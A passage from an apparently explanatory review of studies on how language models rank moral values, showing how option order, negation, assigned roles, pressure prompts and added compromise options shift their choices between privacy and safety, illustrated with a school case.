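P(choose the first option) = exp(θ₁ − θ₂ + *b*) / (1 + exp(θ₁ − θ₂ + *b*))

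Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the scores of the options listed first and second. Suppose a model scores telling the parents one point above keeping the secret, and the pull of the first position is two points. It chooses "tell" 95 per cent of the time when that option comes first, but only 27 per cent when it comes second. The average is 61 per cent, the same as for a model with a mild preference and no position bias at all:

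| Invented model | "Tell" listed first | "Tell" listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference, no position bias | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Stronger preference, strong position bias | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The average also understates how much the second model favours telling the parents. Without position bias, it would choose "tell" 73 per cent of the time. Asking in both orders is good practice, but the average alone doesn't distinguish between the first two models, or between the last two. Mazeika and colleagues' scale for GPT-4o has the same ambiguity.

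Labels can have a similar effect. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined earlier results and found that the way the options were presented had distorted them. Renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers. MoralChoice (2023), the best-known early test of models' moral choices, put about 1,360 scenarios to 28 models, according to The Decoder. The scenarios ranged from whether to brake for a pedestrian to whether to help a terminally ill mother who asks to die. MoralChoice varied the wording of its questions, but many later tests did not.

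### A test of whether models rank moral values

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether any ranking could explain a model's choices, and whether that ranking stayed the same when the order changed. They used seven values from moral foundations theory, according to which people everywhere judge conduct by a small set of concerns: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The list includes physical care, which is close to safety, but not privacy.

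Each question described two wrongs in a sentence each and asked which was morally worse. One wrong against physical care was a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, and one against loyalty was an American ambassador in Britain joking about how stupid Americans are. The researchers wrote questions for all 21 pairs of the seven values, at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model. They put the questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick between January and April 2026. They read off the probability that the model's first token would be "1" or "2", rather than sampling answers.

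They then compared each set with three statistical models of a chooser who ranks values:

- **Weak ranking.** One order exists such that, in every pair, the chooser picks the higher value at least half the time.
- **Decisive ranking.** The same, but the chooser picks the higher value at least 90 per cent of the time.
- **Mixture of rankings.** The chooser holds several orders and draws one at random for each choice.

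The mixture is the least intuitive of the three, but it makes definite predictions. If a chooser puts A above B in 80 per cent of draws and B above C in 80 per cent, then at least 60 per cent of draws must do both, and so put A above C. In general, P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) can't exceed 1. Seven values require further conditions, so the researchers used a computer to check whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible orders could reproduce the probabilities exactly.

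| Model | Weak ranking | Decisive ranking | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 (60%) | 8 (13%) | 13 (22%) |

Sixty per cent is far more than chance would produce. If a model chose at random in each of the 21 pairs, its choices would fit a single order in about one set in 400.

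The rankings were not very robust to reordering. Testing each model at every level of severity in both orders gave 30 comparisons. In 26 of them (87 per cent), reversing the order changed the ranking or, where no ranking fitted, the places where transitivity failed. In eight, it changed whether a weak ranking fitted.

The 87 per cent includes both small and large changes. At the highest severity, GPT-5.2 swapped authority and sanctity, which were next to each other in its ranking. Grok's ranking at the same level went from liberty first and loyalty last to loyalty first and liberty last. Its two rankings agree on only one of the 21 pairs, so in the other 20 Grok favoured the same position both times, whichever wrong was there. One of these two sets of answers was also the only one of Grok's 12 that fit a decisive ranking. A model can therefore appear to have firm, perfectly ordered values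 when it is mostly responding to the layout of the question.

### What happens when the sets are averaged

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair, as many studies do. With these averages, four of the five models fitted both a weak ranking and a mixture, and only Llama 4 fitted neither. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as did most of the people in a 2025 experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues. The ranks of the other values differed by at most one place between models. Gemini's averaged probabilities fitted a mixture, although none of its 12 separate sets did.

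The paper reports that these averaged rankings matched none of the models' individual sets. This is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but not of GPT-5.2. In the paper's detailed results, GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to the one it gave at the fourth level of severity, in both orders.

Averaging makes these tests easier to pass because it pulls probabilities towards 50 per cent. For example, a model that always chose the first option would average 50 per cent on every pair. It would fit both a weak ranking, with all seven values tied, and a mixture in which every order is equally likely. Averaging can also turn rankings into a cycle. In an example from the paper, two sets each fit a single order, but their average puts A above B, B above C, and C above A.

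The averaged ranking could still be informative. The six levels describe different wrongs, so a consistent judge might rank the values differently at each level and have an average that matches none of them. Four models from different companies are also unlikely to arrive at nearly the same average by accident. But they may not have agreed about values. People had rated the wrongs against physical care as more serious than those against loyalty at every level, so a model that judged only how bad each act was would also put physical care first and loyalty last.

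The most important of the test's other limits is that it recorded the first token of an answer, before any reasoning. Wasson and colleagues note that models allowed to elaborate sometimes reach different conclusions, and they leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more orderly. They also had to exclude Claude because Anthropic doesn't provide token probabilities.

The tests are also strict. A change in a probability from 51 to 49 per cent can break a weak ranking. A chooser who prefers A to B and B to C 99 per cent of the time, and A to C 95 per cent of the time, fails the mixture test because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 is more than 1. Llama 4's only decisive set failed this test. The low score for mixtures is therefore weaker evidence of disorder than the reversals are.

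### "Should she?" and "should she not?"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested how adding "not" to a proposal affects models' judgements. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, each with a proposal to agree or disagree with. In one, a repairman who can't afford an operation for his daughter considers robbing a store, and the proposal was either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". They counted agreement with the first, or disagreement with the second, as endorsing the robbery.

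Four small models that anyone can download, including Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 4B, endorsed the actions 24 per cent of the time when the proposal said "should" and 77 per cent when it said "should not". Among larger commercial models, the same change raised endorsement from 25 to 34 per cent in American models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and lowered it from 37 to 21 per cent in Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. In a dilemma about a soldier ordered to fire on a building that may shelter civilians, endorsement rose from 50 to 88 per cent in the American models and fell from 48 to 25 per cent in the Chinese ones. Averaging all the commercial models would have hidden most of these changes. Setting the temperature to zero did not shrink the swings, so random sampling does not explain them.

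Much of the swing may come from how the models used the words "agree" and "disagree". They had to give a decision before explaining it, and nobody told them what agreement meant. Two trained annotators read 198 of the answers, and in 13 per cent the explanation contradicted the decision. A model might disagree that the man should not rob the store, then argue that robbery is wrong. When the whole answer was considered, the estimated share of endorsements was 34 per cent for "should" and 26 per cent for "should not". This change is much smaller than the small models' swing and goes in the opposite direction. The estimates are rough because the sample was small, but they suggest that some models misunderstood the form of the question without changing their view of the robbery.

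Wording can also affect how models answer yes-or-no questions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing over acting. In a second study with 490 people, all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" however the question described the same act, a bias that people did not show. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models showed both biases in more realistic dilemmas too.

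Either bias could distort a finding about privacy and safety. A model that leans towards "no" will seem to protect the pupil's privacy if the staff ask "Should we tell her parents?", but will seem to put her safety first if they ask "Should we keep her secret?" A preference for doing nothing would favour privacy in both cases, because telling the parents is an action and keeping the secret usually is not. A study that always made disclosure the action and asked whether to take it would overstate how much these models value privacy.

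### Whether reasoning makes choices more stable

Models that reason before answering may be more likely to notice that two questions are the same. The best evidence comes from two versions of Grok 4.1 in the study by Elkins and Chun, which measured the largest swing in endorsement across four wordings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The swing was 0.47 for the version without reasoning and 0.20 for the version with it. Two of the four wordings differed by more than the word "not", so the improvement may not be only in handling negation.

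Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results for reasoning models are less encouraging. They tested o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking on 1,200 of their posts. On average, 19.4 per cent of verdicts changed when the researchers asked in a different way, not much less than for models without reasoning. In the three models that reveal their reasoning, the researchers looked for places where the model checked its conclusion or considered another reading. When a model did this under all three ways of asking, its verdicts agreed only 37.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent when it never did. The models seem to check more often when a case is hard, so checking probably doesn't cause the instability, but it doesn't remove it either.

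Reasoning can also change the answer itself, making it more predictable in one dilemma and less predictable in another. GPT-4o was split on the trolley problem, but the reasoning model o1-mini answered yes in 99.2 per cent of 1,000 attempts. On the footbridge version, where one must push a man to his death to save the others, GPT-4o answered no 89 per cent of the time, while o1-mini answered yes 40.1 per cent of the time, answered no 19.4 per cent and refused to answer 33.1 per cent.

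### Training a model to be consistent

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) show in *Consistency Is Not Validity* why training away instability may not be enough. They tried to improve the moral judgement of Gemma 4 4B, a small Google model that reasons before answering, by rewarding it for good arguments. They used 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables*, and confirmed with a logic program that nobody could fulfil both duties in any of them. The model wrote eight arguments at a time, then judged every pair in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training then made the model more likely to write arguments like the winners.

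The trained model was much less sensitive to the order of the options in dilemmas it had not seen. On the difficult questions from MoralChoice, swapping the options reversed 14.3 per cent of the original model's verdicts and 6.6 per cent of the trained model's. The trained model also hedged far less.

The model's judgement did not improve on the other measures. On posts from people seeking advice, it accepted the user's framing of the problem in 7.5 per cent of replies, up from 5.2 per cent. When each party to a conflict told the story in turn, the model still sided with whoever was telling it in 44 per cent of conflicts. Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent.

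A staff member might write, "Her parents obviously have to know, so how should we tell them?" A model trained like this one could give the same advice regardless of the order of the options, without addressing whether the parents should know.

We can be more confident that acceptance of users' framing rose than about how much it rose. The model scored its own replies for acceptance. A larger Gemma model also found a rise when it scored them, but it flagged 54.3 per cent of the original model's replies, compared with 5.2 per cent under self-scoring. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one small model, though two variations on the training gave the same mixture of results. They suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to start from the most readily available premise, which is the user's, but they haven't tested this.

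The improvement in moral dilemmas also did not extend to judging which of two arguments by other people was better. Changing the order of the arguments reversed the trained model's preference in 38.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 29.9 per cent before training. A model's stability in moral dilemmas may therefore be weak evidence of how reliably it judges arguments.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt reduced reversals more than training did, to 2.1 per cent, but acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29 per cent. A developer who tracked only reversals would have chosen this version.

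### Order and framing effects in people

People's moral judgements also depend on presentation. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiment, 72 per cent of participants chose a programme that would save 200 of 600 people from a disease, but only 22 per cent chose the same programme when it was described as letting 400 die. Wasson and colleagues cite later research showing that moral judgements shift with the order of the scenarios and the words used to ask for a verdict, and that people can reverse their preferences in dilemmas about sacrificing someone. They consider it unsettled whether such effects are larger in models than in people.

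Order effects in models and people are hard to compare, partly because the term can mean two things. In research on people, it often means that judging one case influences how they judge the next. Someone who has just refused to push the man off the footbridge may become less willing to pull the lever. Researchers usually put each question to a model in a new conversation, where earlier questions can't influence it, so an order effect there means that the order of the options within a question changes the answer. A model could show no influence from earlier cases and still have a strong bias towards options in a particular position.

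Some famous framing effects are partly responses to different acts, rather than only to different wording. In trolley problems, people approve of pulling a lever to divert the trolley more readily than of pushing a man into its path, but these are different acts. A model that answers the two dilemmas differently may be copying a human bias or recognising a moral difference.

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same questions that people had answered, in the same format. A position bias in the models could then look like a moral disagreement with people, although this seems the fairest comparison. Cheung and colleagues avoided this problem for yes-or-no questions by varying the phrasing for both groups, so they could tell that only the models leaned towards "no".

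People do better than the models on transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues, whose experimental design Wasson and colleagues adopted, found that human moral judgements were consistent with transitive rankings once the analysis allowed for some variability. Researchers have to estimate a person's probabilities from repeated answers, so a small violation can be attributed to sampling error. The models' probabilities were exact, so even the smallest violation counted. This difference in method may explain some of the gap between people and models.

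### Can an unstable chooser have values?

Wasson and colleagues argue that if a model's choices aren't consistent with any ranking, we aren't justified in saying that it weighed the values, however good its explanations are. They treat this consistency, called transitivity, as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of moral competence. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements can't be upheld.

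One reply is that people and models can choose inconsistently and still have values. The people who changed their minds about the disease programme presumably cared about saving lives both times. The invented model with strong position bias changes its usual answer when the options swap places. It still has a preference, because the gap between its two scores never changes, but its choices are a poor guide to that preference.

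If this reply is right and noise and position bias disturb underlying preferences, answers should change mostly where the options are close, and rarely where a preference is strong. Some of the evidence fits. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that rewording most often changed the verdicts that already varied between identical runs. When the larger Gemma 4 model judged pairs of arguments, swapping their order reversed its preference in 16.6 per cent of pairs that people found nearly equal, but in only 2.6 per cent of those where people strongly preferred one. The changes in GPT-5.2's rankings were also mostly small swaps.

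Grok's mirror-image rankings fit less well, because position outweighed almost every difference between the values, including the difference between a man who keeps his wife from leaving home and an ambassador who tells rude jokes. Grok may still have preferences that are too weak to overcome the bias and that averaging both orders would uncover. But they would hardly ever determine what Grok says to a user, who asks the question in only one order.

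The noisy-chooser defence is also weak if it can explain any result. A recovered ranking should predict choices in wordings and formats that the researchers did not use to find it. Many fitted scales predict further choices in the same format, but this is weaker evidence because the scale may reflect that format's biases.

Instability therefore casts more doubt on fine distinctions than on broad tendencies. The models in the transitivity test usually ranked wrongs against physical care among the worst, but wrongs against sanctity appeared at both the top and the bottom of the rankings. If privacy and safety follow the same pattern, a model's advice to tell the parents when the risk of serious harm is 60 per cent may well survive rewording, while its advice at 10 per cent could depend on which option the staff typed first.

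## How context, assigned roles and pressure change the choices

Reordering the options or paraphrasing the question gives a model no reason to change its answer, but many other changes do. For example, if a school's staff learn that a pupil's parents are causing her distress, an assistant that still recommends telling the parents about it has overlooked an important reason not to.

### When a change of verdict is justified

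To tell a justified change from instability, we can ask whether the new version supplies a reason that a careful person would accept as relevant and as favouring the side the model moved towards, even if she disagreed with the new verdict. Such reasons usually come from new facts, a different duty, or an instruction from someone entitled to give it.

| Change to the school case | Does it supply a reason? |
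|---|---|
| A new message raises the risk of serious harm from 10 to 60 per cent | Yes, for telling the parents |
| The parents turn out to be the cause of her distress | Yes, for telling someone else instead |
| The assistant works for a helpline that promises confidentiality | Yes, for keeping the secret, because telling would break a promise |
| The school's rules send every case of self-harm to the nurse | Yes, if the school is entitled to make that rule |
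| The staff type in capitals and demand an instant answer | No |
| The staff ask what a worried parent would say | No, this is a different question |

Some messages mix a reason with something irrelevant. "Decide now, she has left the building and isn't answering her phone" contains an order to hurry and a new fact, and only the fact should affect the verdict. An experimenter who adds both at once can't tell which the model responded to.

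A model can also fail by keeping the same answer when it has been given a good reason to change it. Steerability, which is how far an instruction or assigned role moves a model's choices in the requested direction, is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. The assistant should follow the school's rule about the nurse, but not a rule to ignore pupils in danger. Careful people will sometimes disagree about which instructions are legitimate, and in those cases the test can't settle whether the model was right to change its answer.

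### From general ratings to particular conflicts

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied several kinds of change using a procedure called Conflict-driven Value Probing. It tested ten models: two each from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao series, plus Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

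The values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged ten basic values in a circle so that neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict. The researchers took 12 conflicting pairs, such as power against universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and outlined a public, a professional and a personal dilemma for each. GPT-4o then turned each of the 36 outlines into five detailed stories. Including versions that added roles, pressure, or a favourable or critical framing, there were 1,440 questions for each model.

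The ten values include security, which covers the safety and stability of society, relationships and oneself, but not privacy. The closest value to privacy is self-direction, or independent thought and action, although an independent person can still have little privacy. The study therefore provides only indirect evidence about privacy and safety, from the one pair out of 12 that sets security against self-direction.

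The researchers first compared the models' general ratings with their answers to the dilemmas. For the general ratings, each model read 40 short portraits of people, such as someone who thinks it important to live in secure surroundings, and rated how well each matched its own principles. For the dilemmas, GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 6 by how closely the respondent resembled a person guided by the value being measured. The researchers then subtracted each model's average from its scores to show how it rated each value relative to its other values.

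For all ten models, tradition and benevolence (care for people close to oneself) were higher in the dilemmas than in the general ratings. Self-direction rose in eight models. Conformity and power fell in nine, and universalism fell in eight. Security rose in five and fell in the other five.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a move from abstract ideals to pragmatic priorities. It would pass the test for a justified change, because a dilemma contains facts that a portrait leaves out. But the comparison may partly reflect which values the dilemmas paired. They always set tradition against self-direction, stimulation or hedonism, while the portraits presented each value without a competing one.

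### Speaking for someone else

The researchers illustrate why they tested roles by imagining a government that proposes total data surveillance to prevent terrorism. A model told to argue as a security official would lean towards national safety, and one told to argue as a civil-rights activist would lean towards privacy. The paper gives no separate result for this example.

In the experiment, each model answered the same dilemmas with no role, with a role that favoured a given value, and with a role that favoured the opposing value. If roles work as expected, the value should score highest with the role that favours it, lower with no role, and lowest with the opposing role. This order held strictly in 93 of the 100 cases (ten models times ten values). Four of the others were ties and three were small reversals.

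The average gap between the supporting and opposing roles was 2.46 points. Security had the smallest gap, at 1.58, and was the only value whose average stayed above zero in the opposing role. But models differed greatly. GPT-5.6 Sol's score for security fell only from 2.22 to 1.65 when the role changed, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview's fell from 2.39 to −0.35.

The researchers also told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone whose every decision follows a single supreme principle, in effect an instruction to give one value lexical priority. Whichever of the ten values they named came first in the model's answers, even power, which had previously ranked ninth for GPT-5.2 and last for Qwen3-Max.

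These results show that the models can take a side on request, but not that their own judgements are weak. The roles, such as "a national strategist focused on maximizing state power and resource control", also made the desired answer obvious. Results from a role such as school counsellor would be harder to interpret, because a counsellor has real duties of confidentiality as well as a point of view.

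*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out what a particular person would decide. The researchers collected 345 high-stakes dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and government. In one, a bank teller has accidentally paid a customer $900 too much and will lose her job over it. The branch could take the money from the customer's account without permission. For each dilemma, the researchers wrote 11 descriptions of "Character A", 3,795 in all, giving the character different views of the values at stake. Fourteen models then judged whether Character A would find the action acceptable, answering yes, no or ambiguous.

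The models did well when Character A saw both sides but favoured one, and badly when Character A gave both equal weight:

| Model | Favours one value | Weighs both equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.4% correct | 24.1% correct |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.2% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 97.0% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 123B | 85.2% | 62.9% |

Mistral 123B was the best of the 14 models at recognising ambivalence. Two people unfamiliar with the study answered questions on 50 of the dilemmas and got 92.8 per cent right across all the categories, so the questions were clear enough to answer. If the school's counsellor thought telling the parents and keeping the secret were equally defensible, most of these models would probably report that she had made up her mind.

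Models also struggled with characters who had once favoured one value but now gave both equal weight. On average, accuracy was 43 percentage points lower for the character's current view than for the earlier one. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that models adapt poorly to new values. But the correct answer about the current view was always "ambiguous", which the models tended to avoid anyway, and this may explain much of the drop. When the character had considered a challenge but kept the original view, accuracy dropped by only 21 points on average, and by about four or five for GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek 3.1.

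The study also offers a better measure of steerability, because it takes account of where the model started. Suppose a scale runs from 0, where a model always favours privacy, to 1, where it always favours safety. The steerability towards each value is the share of the available distance that the model moves:

towards privacy = (*b* − *p*) / *b*

towards safety = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the model's position without any character description, *p* its position after reading about someone who favours privacy, and *s* its position after reading about someone who favours safety. If *b* is 0.6, *p* is 0.15 and *s* is 0.9, the model has moved 75 per cent of the way to the end of the scale in each case. Subtraction would give 0.45 and 0.3, and make the model look easier to steer towards privacy than towards safety.

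With this measure, Lee and colleagues found that models with a strong preference for one value were somewhat harder to steer towards its rival. The correlation was weak, at −0.24, and when model families were analysed separately, it was significant only for Qwen and Llama. Steering usually worked better when the question was about Character A than when it addressed the model as the person deciding. An exception was steering towards safety over self-esteem, which worked better when the model was the one deciding. The researchers suggest this is because training had emphasised safety, but they did not test that.

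### What pressure adds

In Conflict-driven Value Probing, the pressure version told the model that it alone had the power to act and that any delay would cause "total systemic failure". The model had to choose one of two values immediately, could not propose a compromise, and had to defend its choice as a necessary evil.

Security rose in all ten models, by an average of 0.58 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.85). The rise ranged from 0.07 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.29 for Qwen3-Max. Hedonism fell in every model, and self-direction fell in seven. Achievement and conformity mostly rose, while tradition and stimulation mostly fell.

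Some of the extra weight the models gave security under pressure may be justified. The prompt stated as a fact that delay would be disastrous, and a careful person who believed it would also give security more weight. The stories also differed because the researchers had told GPT-4o to make them urgent and rule out compromise. The experiment therefore combines new facts with a commanding tone and a forced choice, so it doesn't establish that models abandon freedom for safety under stress.

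A follow-up with Qwen3-Max partly separates them. It added a milder prompt that mentioned limited time but no catastrophe, and a harsher one that threatened "total annihilation". Changes across the ten values followed a similar pattern under all three prompts, with an average correlation of 0.84. This suggests the threat of catastrophe was not the only cause. It doesn't show how much the threat contributed, because the correlation would stay high even if every change were half as large under the milder prompt. All three prompts also pushed the model to choose between two options.

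When a prompt said that putting self-direction first could cause harm and asked for an assessment, none of the ten models turned against self-direction on average. Five turned against security when a prompt criticised it in the same way. Under pressure, however, the models tended to give self-direction less priority. How firmly a model defends a value in discussion is therefore a poor predictor of which values it gives up in an emergency.

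All these scores depend on GPT-4o, which wrote the stories and judged the answers. The researchers compared its scores with those of three data science students on 150 answers from six of the ten models. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the students' at 0.75 on average, about the same as the students' scores did with one another (0.76). The comparison left out the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

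A bias could appear only under pressure even if agreement is good overall. An answer to an emergency prompt will probably mention danger and stability whichever option it favours, and a judge could mistake those words for a commitment to security. The models had to pick one of two values in this condition, so counting their choices would have been a way to check the scores, but the paper reports only the scores.

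### What a third and fourth option reveal

Ordinary two-option dilemmas also rule out compromise, though less openly than the pressure prompt did. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two options to each of 307 dilemmas. About half of the dilemmas came from film plots, and the rest were dilemmas for AI systems adapted from AIRiskDilemmas. One new option was a compromise that kept something important from each side. The other reframed the problem, for example by bringing in a person or institution that the original options left out.

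In the school case, the compromise could be for a counsellor to speak to the pupil today and call her parents only if the risk is high. A reframing could be to ask the pupil which adult she wants with her when she tells her parents.

Fifteen models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and five people for each dilemma chose among the four options. Both people and models often chose the compromise over either original option. Choosing a new option passes the test for a justified change, because it may protect both values better than the old ones. A model that picks "tell the parents" from two options and "counsellor first" from four hasn't contradicted itself, because its first answer only showed which of two unsatisfactory options it ranked higher.

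People wrote the new options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Who wrote the options made a large difference to the models but hardly any to people.

| Who chose | New options written by people | New options written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% chose a new option | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Average of all 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

The models chose new options written by people much less often than people did, and new options written by GPT-5 much more often. These differences nearly cancel out over all 307 dilemmas, where the rates of choosing a new option work out at about 61 per cent for people and 60 per cent for the models. Random choice would give 50 per cent, since two of the four options were new.

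The other models showed almost the same gap, so GPT-5 wasn't simply favouring its own work. The models may prefer the way language models write, or GPT-5's suggestions may have been better. Choi and colleagues caution that the two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, which could explain the gap. People chose new options equally often in both sets, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. If style is the cause, the models' change of choice fails the test, since a careful person wouldn't approve a plan for the pupil because of how it was written.

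The instructions also favoured compromise, because they told models to consider whether an option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict. With a neutral prompt, all 12 models tested chose the new options less often. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 66.1 to 53.4 per cent.

Compromise was less popular in the film-based dilemmas about safety and security, where the new options rarely won. Choi and colleagues suggest that people and models want decisive action when someone could be hurt. However, the dataset has few dilemmas of this kind, and the compromises in them may have been worse options.

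The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label the values behind each choice. In the film-based dilemmas, privacy's share of the labels rose slightly when the new options were available, by 2.0 percentage points for people and 1.8 for GPT-5. The share for "wisdom" rose most, by 5.8 points for people and 8.4 for GPT-5. A labeller may call almost any sensible compromise wise, so this increase is weak evidence about priorities. Still, the same chooser can get a different value ranking depending on how many options the researchers provide.

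The human results come from only 31 people, aged 19 to 34, across the two-option and four-option experiments combined. Different people answered each version, so the experiments could not track whether individuals changed their minds.

### Priorities stated in a system prompt

A company that deploys a model can tell it which value comes first. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, tested this with five fairly small models: three sizes of Qwen2.5, Mistral 7B and Phi-4. They gave each model the same request under system prompts with opposite priorities. For example, they told the model in one prompt to prevent harm even if its answer was less complete, and in the other to be fully useful even at some risk. Another model, Kimi K2.6, scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it protected each value. An answer counted as violating the instruction if it scored higher on the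 lower-priority value.

When harmlessness conflicted with privacy, the priority stated in the prompt seems to have made little difference to which value the model favoured. Suppose the model favours harmlessness in 90 per cent of answers, whichever value the prompt puts first. Then 90 per cent of answers violate a prompt that puts privacy first, but only 10 per cent violate one that puts harmlessness first, so knowing only the prompt is enough to predict most of the violations. If the model followed both prompts equally well, knowing the prompt would not help.

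Che and Wu measured this kind of predictability on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. The invented example would score 0.90. The choice between harmlessness and privacy scored above 0.875 in all five models, so the same value must usually have won under both prompts. Che and Wu don't report which value won, or how often the models followed their instructions overall.

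This result covers only answers that clearly favoured one value over the other. Harmlessness and privacy formed one of six pairs in which both values protect someone, and over half of the Qwen2.5 models' answers on those six pairs did not clearly favour either value. Each pair also had only about 20 requests. If most of the requests for harmlessness and privacy involved a serious danger and a minor loss of privacy, a model could reasonably put harmlessness first despite its instructions.

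Specific instructions may work better than general priorities. In the Slack simulation described earlier, a strong, specific instruction stopped nearly all the agents from revealing something told in confidence. The models were different, but the contrast suggests that the school should tell its assistant exactly what to keep secret, and from whom, instead of only telling it that privacy comes first.

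Che and Wu mainly wanted to know whether a model represents different value conflicts internally in a common way. They looked at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and reduced them to a single number *z* for each request and answer. Each value *i* has a fixed loading λ*ᵢ*, and the predicted margin between two values is

margin = (λ*ᵢ* − λ*ⱼ*) × *z*

A positive margin means that value *i* is predicted to win. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the prediction depends on the difference between two scores, but here *z* changes with the situation, so the predicted winner for the same pair of values can change too.

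The common scale worked best for conflicts involving helpfulness or a user's autonomy, and less well for conflicts between two protective values, such as honesty and privacy. It seems to capture how much a model favours protecting people over doing what the user asks. If so, it would help predict whether the assistant complies with a request for a pupil's messages, but not whether it puts her privacy above her safety.

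### Priorities that hold only within a context

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, build this dependence on context into their description of a model's priorities. They draw a graph whose points are values and instructions. An arrow runs from one point to another if the model favours the first over the second in a given context *C*. They write the model's decision *D* between two options as a probability:

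*p*(*D* | *A*₁, *A*₂, *C*)

Changing the context can reverse an arrow, so each context has its own graph instead of the model having a single ranking. Arrows within a graph can also form a circle, as the head teacher's preferences among the three contracts do.

In one of their examples, a user asks a model to summarise the morning's emails and, for privacy, to leave out the senders' names. The user then asks who sent the email about a deadline, which conflicts with the earlier rule. Under the test for a justified change, the model may give the name, since the person who made the rule can also relax it. If the user's employer had made the rule, the user's request would not be a good enough reason to give the name.

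In the school, the graph for a 1 per cent risk might have an arrow from privacy to safety, while the graph for a 60 per cent risk might have one from safety to privacy. Merging the graphs would make these choices look contradictory, but they are consistent: the staff's formula for disclosure produces both arrows with the same weights, because only the probability of harm has changed.

Tang and colleagues conclude that it will be very hard to give a model one stable set of priorities, because the graph of its priorities changes with context and may be inconsistent. The changes alone don't support such a pessimistic conclusion. A doctor who keeps most secrets but reports a dangerous infection has stable priorities, even though safety outranks privacy only in the second case. It is more worrying if, within a single context, a model ranks one value above a second, the second above a third, and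 the third above the first, unless the stakes differ between those comparisons.

The account is also too flexible to explain a model's choices by itself. If every prompt counts as a new context, some collection of graphs will fit any behaviour, even always picking the first option. Tang and colleagues also leave open how to measure whether a model favours one option over another. To make the account testable, researchers would have to state in advance which features of a situation may reverse an arrow. In the school case, these could include the risk to the pupil, any promises made to her and the school's rules, but not the order in which a teacher typed the options.

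## How people in different countries and groups weigh privacy against safety

When people choose between privacy and safety, they rely on their beliefs about the facts as well as their values. If parents in one country want a school to read pupils' messages and parents in another don't, the first group may care more about safety, but they may also trust the school more or think more pupils are in danger.

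### Priorities stated without a cost

The World Values Survey, which interviews people in dozens of countries every few years, includes a question about whether freedom or security matters more. In its seventh wave, which began in 2017, nearly 75 per cent of Americans chose freedom, by far the highest share of any country, according to *Freedom or Security*, an independent analysis of the data. China and Indonesia were at the low end. The World Values Survey's *Freedom and Equality* (2024) catalogue entry lists 2,596 people in the American sample, so the figure should be accurate to within a few points.

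The choice between freedom and security is only loosely related to the choice between privacy and physical safety. Freedom includes speech, travel and choosing a government, while security can mean a steady job as well as protection from crime or war. Someone who fears identity theft might count privacy as security. The question also omits the stakes, as do questionnaires in which models rank values by name.

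The same wave included questions on whether governments should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public, to monitor e-mail and other online communication, and to collect information about people without their knowledge. These questions are much more directly about privacy, and they separate being watched in public from having one's messages read. But their wording includes no benefit from surveillance. A respondent who opposes monitoring e-mail may think it wrong no matter how many crimes it prevents, or may doubt that it prevents any.

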